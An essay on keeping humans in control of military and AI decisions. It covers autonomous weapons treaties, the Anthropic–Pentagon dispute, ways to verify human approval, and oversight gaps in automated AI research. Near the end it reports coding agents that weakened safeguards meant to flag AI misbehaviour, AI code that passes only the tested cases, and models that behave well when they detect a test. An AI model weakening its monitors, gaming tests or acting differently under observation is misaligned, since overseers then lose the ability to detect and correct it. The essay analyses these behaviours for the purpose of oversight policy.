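Warships face a similar problem, because a missile that flies just above the sea at 300 metres per second may appear over the horizon only 20 km away, leaving about a minute to stop it. For decades, navies have used guns that can track and fire at such missiles automatically. An officer decides when to switch on the automatic mode, so a human still makes a decision at a point when there is time to make it.

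### From chess partner to spectator

Chess shows how a person's contribution to a human-machine team can shrink to nothing. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who then promoted a form of chess in which people played with computer help. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers, against opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs used three ordinary computers and were skilled at deciding which positions to examine and which program's analysis to trust.

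Pairing a person with a chess program worked while programs had weaknesses a person could spot. The best human players are now rated about 2,850, while the best programs exceed 3,500 on computer rating lists. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but under the usual formula, a player rated 700 points lower can expect less than 2% of the available points. A person who overrules such a program will therefore nearly always make the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws, so the person choosing among the computer's suggestions now rarely changes the result.

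People still play and watch human chess because they care who wins and tournaments ban all players from using computers. Organisers can enforce the ban by searching players and comparing their moves with a program's, but a country has no right to search its rival's command centre.

The human partner in chess also had only one task, to find better moves. An officer who approves air strikes may be worse than a machine at recognising a target but still be able to refuse an unlawful order.

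### A company that kept its limits alone

A group that keeps a limit when others don't may lose its customers to them, as Wiltshire's shearmen did when they refused the gig mill. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a similar dispute with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to allow "any lawful use" of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the department use it for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

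Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, but that the weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic was therefore not asking the military to keep a human step permanently. Amodei also reported that the department had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He called these threats contradictory, because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

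The government soon announced the label. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the military use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

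The wording doesn't cover cases where neither law nor policy requires human control. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so the department can't loosen the limit by changing them later. OpenAI also keeps its models in data centres, where its staff can monitor their use, and doesn't install them on weapons. This adds protection, because a weapon that depends on a distant data centre can't keep choosing targets after losing its connection. But while the connection lasts, the limit still depends on OpenAI noticing a forbidden use and acting on it.

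Courts reached different conclusions about the government's response. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though her order still let the Pentagon choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, an appeals court upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider in October, and the request was still pending on 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

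The military has good reason to worry that software might refuse a task during an operation, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. However, the dispute shows that one supplier can do little to keep people in military decisions when another is ready to replace it. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from building them with another company's AI. It may have had some influence on its rivals, since OpenAI announced the same two limits and a third on other high-stakes automated decisions.

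### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rivals can avoid losing to one another if they all keep the human step. But each will be tempted to drop it secretly unless

p × L > G

G is what a cheater gains, p is the chance that others catch it, and L is what it loses if caught. If G is $10 million and L is $50 million, p must be above 20% for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

Promising to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is fairly easy, because a country gains little by automating them. The United States and China both have nuclear missiles that would probably survive a surprise attack, so neither needs to fire back within seconds. A mistaken launch could also lead to the destruction of the country that automated the decision. In 1983, the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and if a machine had been in charge of the response, it might have launched.

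On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement.

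The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't mention the systems that warn of an attack or advise a leader how to respond. A president who had only a few minutes and saw only an AI's conclusion might approve a launch without being able to judge that conclusion. The American summary also doesn't describe a way for either country to check that the other is keeping its word.

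### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In November 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen, China. The main account of their agreement comes from a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later described the agreement as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

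The second version is much weaker because a general could order an offensive and let machines choose every target. Neither version specifies whether the person must approve the decision, watch the machine or merely receive a report.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A promise this vague may still affect what the two governments do, but each can later claim it agreed to something narrower.

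In September, the two countries took a more practical step by agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). If a drone attacked a ship by mistake, the country that owned the drone could use such a channel to explain before the other country retaliated. This would help even if neither country trusted the other's promises about human control.

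### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference in Geneva decided to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. It met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Any one of the 128 countries in the treaty can block a decision.

More than 100 countries wanted a binding law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others wanted to negotiate it within a year. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) describes a slower plan from Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

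The conference instead told countries to draft "by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The Guardian reported that Russian objections defeated the stronger plan, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The same countries can object again when the draft is ready.

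Countries that want to ban autonomous weapons could write their own treaty, as many did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries have joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might lose members for the same reason if the countries they feared most did not join.

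### Why outsiders can't easily see a human step

Inspectors can use satellite images to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a drone waits for human approval, because two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that somebody can change in minutes. A government could show its approval records, but it might have forged them, and genuine ones could reveal military secrets. An inspector who watched an officer approve each strike would still have to find out whether the officer was checking anything, since some approvals have reportedly taken about 20 seconds.

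An inspector who knows how many operators a country has and how many strikes it carries out can detect some false claims that humans review each strike carefully. Suppose 30 operators work in three equal shifts, so ten are always on duty and together provide 14,400 minutes of attention a day. If the country carries out 14,400 strikes a day, the operators can spend an average of at most one minute on each, which is too little for a careful review.

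Jamming can also provide evidence of whether humans are approving drone attacks. If drones keep finding and attacking new targets after an enemy cuts their radio links, nobody can be approving those attacks. But observers might confuse these drones with ones that are only finishing an attack on a target an operator chose earlier.

Cryptography could make approval records harder to change unnoticed. When an officer approves a strike, the military could publish a short code calculated from the record. The code wouldn't reveal the target, but it would no longer match if somebody changed the record later. After an incident, investigators could ask for a few records and compare them with the published codes. This couldn't prove that a person, rather than a program, had given the approval.

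A physical lock might help with that. American nuclear weapons have devices that prevent detonation without the right code, and other weapons could need a key that only an operator holds. Inspectors could examine such a lock without seeing all of the weapon's software. But the weapon's owner might remove the lock once a war began, when cheating would be most valuable.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

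Some writers take hope from Japan, which supposedly gave up firearms for more than two centuries. The best-known account is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American essayist. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths soon made them in large numbers for civil wars. The Tokugawa family won those wars and ruled from the early 1600s. According to Perrin, its government put gunsmiths under central control, approved few orders, and let the country return to swords.

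Perrin gives several reasons. Japan had a large warrior class, the samurai, who disliked a weapon that let a barely trained farmer kill a skilled swordsman. Swords were also symbols of rank and honour. In addition, the country was hard to invade. If Perrin is right, Japan deliberately protected a human skill by rejecting a more effective technology.

However, Japan never got rid of its guns. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how villagers used them for hunting and for scaring animals away from crops. Lords kept guns in their armouries and had to supply gunners when the government called for them, and some samurai went on studying gunnery. The government also used guns to crush a major rebellion in 1637 and 1638. Peace explains much of the decline in gun-making, since lords who weren't fighting had less reason to buy new weapons.

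Perrin's claim about progress is better supported, because Japanese guns improved little while European ones became faster and more reliable. But the Tokugawa imposed this restraint on rival lords without their agreement. They had defeated the lords and made them leave their wives and heirs in the capital, Edo, as hostages. L in the inequality above was very large, because a lord caught building a modern army could lose his lands or his life.

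Isolation let Japan fall behind in weapons with little risk. From the 1630s, the government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and tightly restricted foreign trade, which made it harder for lords to buy better guns. Distance and the sea probably mattered more than these laws, because the laws could not have stopped an invasion fleet, and for two centuries no foreign power sent one.

In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa government and the lords hurried to buy modern weapons, and in 1868 an alliance of lords with well-armed troops overthrew the government. Japan had neglected its guns during two centuries without a serious foreign threat, but it began to replace them within a few years of the Americans' arrival.

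## Human approval in AI research and AI-run work

A company that lets AI make its decisions can move much faster than one that waits for people. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) expected this speed to push companies, and perhaps armies and governments, to hand over more and more decisions to AI, even if it reliably did what people intended. Schulman suggested that capable AI systems should ask a person before taking any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone.

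The person approving an action would have to understand the reasons for it, its drawbacks and its benefits, not just press "OK". The AI might therefore have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

A quiz would help against approval fatigue. If it has five questions with four choices each, and the person must get at least four right, someone who clicks at random has about a 1.6% chance of passing (5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵). But passing doesn't prove that the lesson was honest. If the AI leaves out the best reason to keep an employee, a manager can answer every question correctly and still fire the wrong person, so somebody other than the AI should write some of the questions.

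In Schulman's plan, the AI enforces the limit on itself, which works only if the AI follows its instructions. A bank could add an external check by refusing large payments without a code that only a person holds. The threshold also has to be set carefully, because an AI that must ask before spending $10,000 could make twenty payments of $9,000 without asking.

Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed" and expected strong pressure to drop the approvals because they slow things down. He worried even more that regulators would use such rules to stop AI from doing work it should be allowed to do, and cited New York's subway conductors as a job that lobbying had preserved. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by tying the rule to an action instead of an occupation. For example, they could require a person to approve every dismissal, which protects employees, instead of requiring every personnel office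 to employ ten people, which mainly protects personnel staff.

### Limiting what companies build

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to stop companies from building the most dangerous systems, which would combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre would allow "Tool AI" that lacks this combination, such as a system that is brilliant at designing drugs but cannot run a company.

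Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and heavier regulation as risk increases. The cap on running AI would also limit how fast it works, which would give people more time to respond.

Inspectors could check compliance with a cap on computing power more easily than with a human approval requirement, because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow systems as capable as ones that would have needed eight times the cap at the start.

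Microsoft's September draft of rules for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task it can complete only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

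These rules would help someone stop a model, but that person must first notice that something is wrong. Schulman's quiz addresses this by making sure someone understands a decision before the AI acts. Aguirre's caps would still offer some protection if a model ignored its training and the person failed to notice.

### When checking costs more than doing

Schulman's approvals would need a lot of human time, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect to become the main limit on what an economy can safely do with AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result falls much less:

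cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer can find out in seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to find out whether buying a company was a mistake. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some outcomes. But if an expert has twice the experience and earns three times as much, each check costs 1.5 times as much.

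Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four zones by whether AI can do them more cheaply than a person and whether anyone can afford to check the result.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing code that sorts a list, which a programmer can test in seconds |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Summarising a huge police file, where finding an omission means rereading the file |
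| Human artisan | No | Yes | Fixing a leaking pipe, where anyone can see whether it still drips |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Building trust between two hostile governments |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks move into the top two rows. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and people can afford to verify a particular 30 of them. At first AI does 20 tasks, including 15 of those 30, so 5 of the tasks it does go unverified. Later it does 80, including all 30, so 50 go unverified.

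A firm may gain by leaving work unverified even when others lose. Suppose AI writes building inspection reports for almost nothing, but one in 100 contains an error that does $20,000 of harm. The expected harm is $200 a report, so a $50 check that catches the errors is worth paying for. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, skipping the check saves it $50 a report and costs it $20 on average. Making the firm liable for all the harm would give it a reason to check.

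### Is human oversight unstable?

Catalini and colleagues call today's arrangement, in which people check AI's work, "dynamically unstable". Firms stop hiring the juniors who would have become expert checkers. The remaining experts face what the paper calls the codifier's curse, in which every correction they make produces training data that helps AI replace them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related loop in which poor oversight feeds back into training, so a model could learn from approvals given without thought.

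The equations in the model support a weaker claim. In its simplest version, experience settles at

S* = (T_work + T_practice) / d

where T_work and T_practice are the shares of people's time that they spend doing the work and practising it, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend 40% of their time on the work and 10% on practice, and d is 0.1, experience settles at 5. If AI takes over all the work, it falls to 1 and verification becomes five times as expensive. If people then spend half their time practising, it returns to 5.

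In this model, oversight therefore declines when people lose practice, unless somebody pays to replace that practice. A firm may have little reason to pay if competitors can hire away the experts it trains.

Another equation in the model describes alignment, meaning how closely AI does what people intend:

alignment = T / (T + ηΔ)

T is the share of human time spent steering and checking AI. Δ is the gap between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to verify, and η is how quickly AI drifts from people's intentions when they can't check it. If T and ηΔ are both 0.1, alignment settles at 50%. If the gap triples, alignment falls to 25% unless people also triple T to 0.3.

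This also doesn't show that oversight must fail. The gap can't exceed 100% of tasks, so if drift is slow enough, limited human time can keep alignment high. Whether oversight fails depends heavily on the rate of drift, which Catalini and colleagues don't measure. Their model is more useful for showing what would help, such as making firms liable, paying for practice, and building tools that reveal mistakes sooner.

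### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a way to track whether people are keeping up with automated AI research. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, so approving research without understanding it doesn't count.

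A lab's staff can have enough time to review its experiments properly and still do too little review. Suppose the experiments need 100 hours of careful review a week. Staff could provide 120 hours, but they are busy and provide only 80, which leaves a gap of 20. AI agents then triple the number of experiments, so 300 hours of review are needed, and take over enough routine work for staff to provide 200. The gap grows to 100 hours, although people are reviewing more than twice as much as before.

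Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them constantly in ways that human employees would not accept. Better AI may make fewer mistakes and help people find the ones that remain. But it may also produce results that people struggle to understand, and companies may cut the research staff who could have reviewed them. Faster progress also raises the stakes, because a decision to train the next model could bring a much larger jump in ability than it does today.

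Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many AI errors reviewers miss. They recommend interpreting several together. A rise in high-stakes decisions by AI might be harmless if the AI makes few mistakes, but would be alarming if defects were also rising.

### How much AI research people still do

AI companies have begun to publish some figures of this kind. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) covers a securities filing in which Anthropic also reported that its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude led under human supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates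 Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest figures, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives those of Google DeepMind.

| Company | What it measured | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% in September |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work led by Claude | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents completed without help | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
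| OpenAI | Tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents completed without help | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88%, reported in October |

These figures are compatible, because an AI can write nearly all of a program while a person tells it what to write and has it fix mistakes. The need for people also varies by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

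OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the one close look outsiders have had at how much AI speeds up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the estimate was 1.4 times when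 METR included other companies' models.

Readers can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own in October. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

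### What the figures leave out

None of these figures measures how much faster research would go without human approvals. Most of the help that people gave probably wasn't a step deliberately kept for humans. When a Google engineer rescues a stuck agent, for example, the work would fail without the engineer. To measure how much its approvals delay work, Google would need to count the changes that an agent could have finished alone and record how long they waited for a person.

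Changes in what people delegate also distort the trend. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March. If the researchers learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research either. One reader discussing an analysis by METR researcher Kwa noted that if coding used to take half of researchers' time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding could at most double their useful output. Much of the extra code may also test ideas that nobody would have bothered to try when coding took longer.

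Computing power is another possible explanation for faster progress. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power used for experiments matters too, and uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

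Labour here includes work by AI. Doubling both labour and research compute would double the rate of progress, and compute would account for 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more compute, and calculates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

An experiment can control for several of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave each participant eight hours of active human time to speed up the same model-training script, and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

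This shows how much more people can do in an hour with a better model, but not how much time they would save by no longer approving its work. To measure that, a company could use the same model for similar tasks and randomly choose which ones need approval. It could then compare the two groups by the time taken, including time spent waiting for approval, and the number of serious errors that get through.

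### Proposals to slow automated research

OpenAI says in a post that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it also argues there that the benefits of automated research don't make rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, "an outcome we should pursue". OpenAI wants the decision whether to pursue it to depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices.

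OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on the same day, calling for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he thinks no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed.

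A voluntary slowdown would face pressure from inside the companies as well as from rivals. In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. Cutting headcount would also remove people who could check the agents' work.

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would warn the public but wouldn't slow anyone down. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of a legal minimum for human involvement in AI research. If that minimum were measured only in hours or employees, a company could comply by paying people to approve everything. The law would be harder to evade if it specified particular decisions, such as starting a large training run, and required evidence that the people making them had understood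 the risks.

Tadepalli's analysis favours limits on the computing power that companies use for research. The limit would have to cover the whole company. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers shifted to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction still contained the model that caused concern but did little to slow research overall.

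Somebody must also decide when a limit takes effect. Under Anthropic's safety policy, one threshold is met when AI plausibly at least doubles the pace of overall progress, or when the company expects it to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, though the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outside evaluators can press a company to acknowledge such things sooner, but here they depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could redact what they published.

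### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics shows how people can stop checking each step without giving up correctness. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude and guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

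The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Reading it at one line every ten seconds would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work. Nobody had to read it all, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

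People still had to make sure that the computer had checked the right thing. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and gives another. It can be written as:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

A mathematician can read this statement in a minute and then examine the definitions behind it. If someone had defined ζ wrongly, Lean might have certified a valid proof of a different statement. People also need to check that the proof adds no assumptions, since the hypothesis is easy to prove if the proof assumes it.

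People who rely on a machine-checked proof must also trust the checker. Lean passes each proof to a small core program that applies a fixed set of logical rules, so a mistake in an AI-written proof can get through only if the core program also has a fault. Running separately written checkers reduces that risk. Formal checking avoids much of the danger of using one AI to review another, because the result doesn't depend on whether an argument sounds convincing.

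A certified proof may still teach people very little. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November and that computer checks also confirmed. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five weeks of full-time work. They would already know the theorem is true, but they might learn why and find ideas to use elsewhere.

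### Asking authors to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to preserve this understanding. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee for its 2027 conference warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. But each author can submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video.

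Like Schulman's quiz, the rule lets AI do the work but requires a person to understand it. A video is easier to fake than a quiz, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. But authors who know nothing about their paper risk embarrassing themselves in public, so the rule may still discourage careless submissions.

The new rules haven't kept submissions down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 at earlier conferences. Reviewers therefore have about twice as many papers to judge, the problem Catalini and colleagues expect when producing work becomes cheaper than checking it.

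Live questions would test understanding better, but they take more time. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them. A committee can do this for a few finalists, but a conference would struggle to do it for 1,665 papers.

### Work without an exact specification

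A proof is unusually easy to hand over to a machine because people can state exactly what they want beforehand and an independent checker can test the whole result. Some other tasks share these advantages. Finding two numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Although a computer can't determine whether teachers will dislike a school timetable, it can confirm that the timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once.

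Software is harder to specify. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took around 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code, and it still assumes that the hardware works correctly. Most programs have only tests, which cover some of the situations in which they will run. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, but an AI can pass tests by writing code that works only for the tested cases.

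AI research includes both easily specified work and work that nobody knows how to specify. Participants in METR's experiment had to make a script run faster, which could be measured by timing it. A model's honesty is much harder to measure, because a dishonest model may behave well when it detects a test. Chan and colleagues warn that automation may therefore speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on its safety. If so, the best use of the time companies save by automating work on abilities would be to have their researchers work on safety.

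When people can't specify a whole job, they can often separate out the parts they can specify. A computer can check whether a benefits payment is correct given the claimant's recorded earnings, but those records don't show whether a mistake was deliberate, so a clerk still needs to phone the claimant. In drug research, AI could search millions of molecules before chemists test the most promising ones in a laboratory. The tests give people evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's explanation of why a molecule should work.

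People can also control what an AI can reach, even if they can't follow everything it does. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A company could require two people to approve any change to its monitoring software, and block agents from making one without that approval. Such changes are rare compared with ordinary code edits, so careful approval would delay little research.

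People can require human approval before an AI takes actions that are hard to undo. The AI could draft a thousand contracts or design a new model on its own, but it would need approval to sign a contract or start training the model. If nobody is available to decide, the system needs a safe default. Catalini and colleagues recommend designing AI to become more cautious when oversight weakens, so an agent that gets no answer could save its work and stop.
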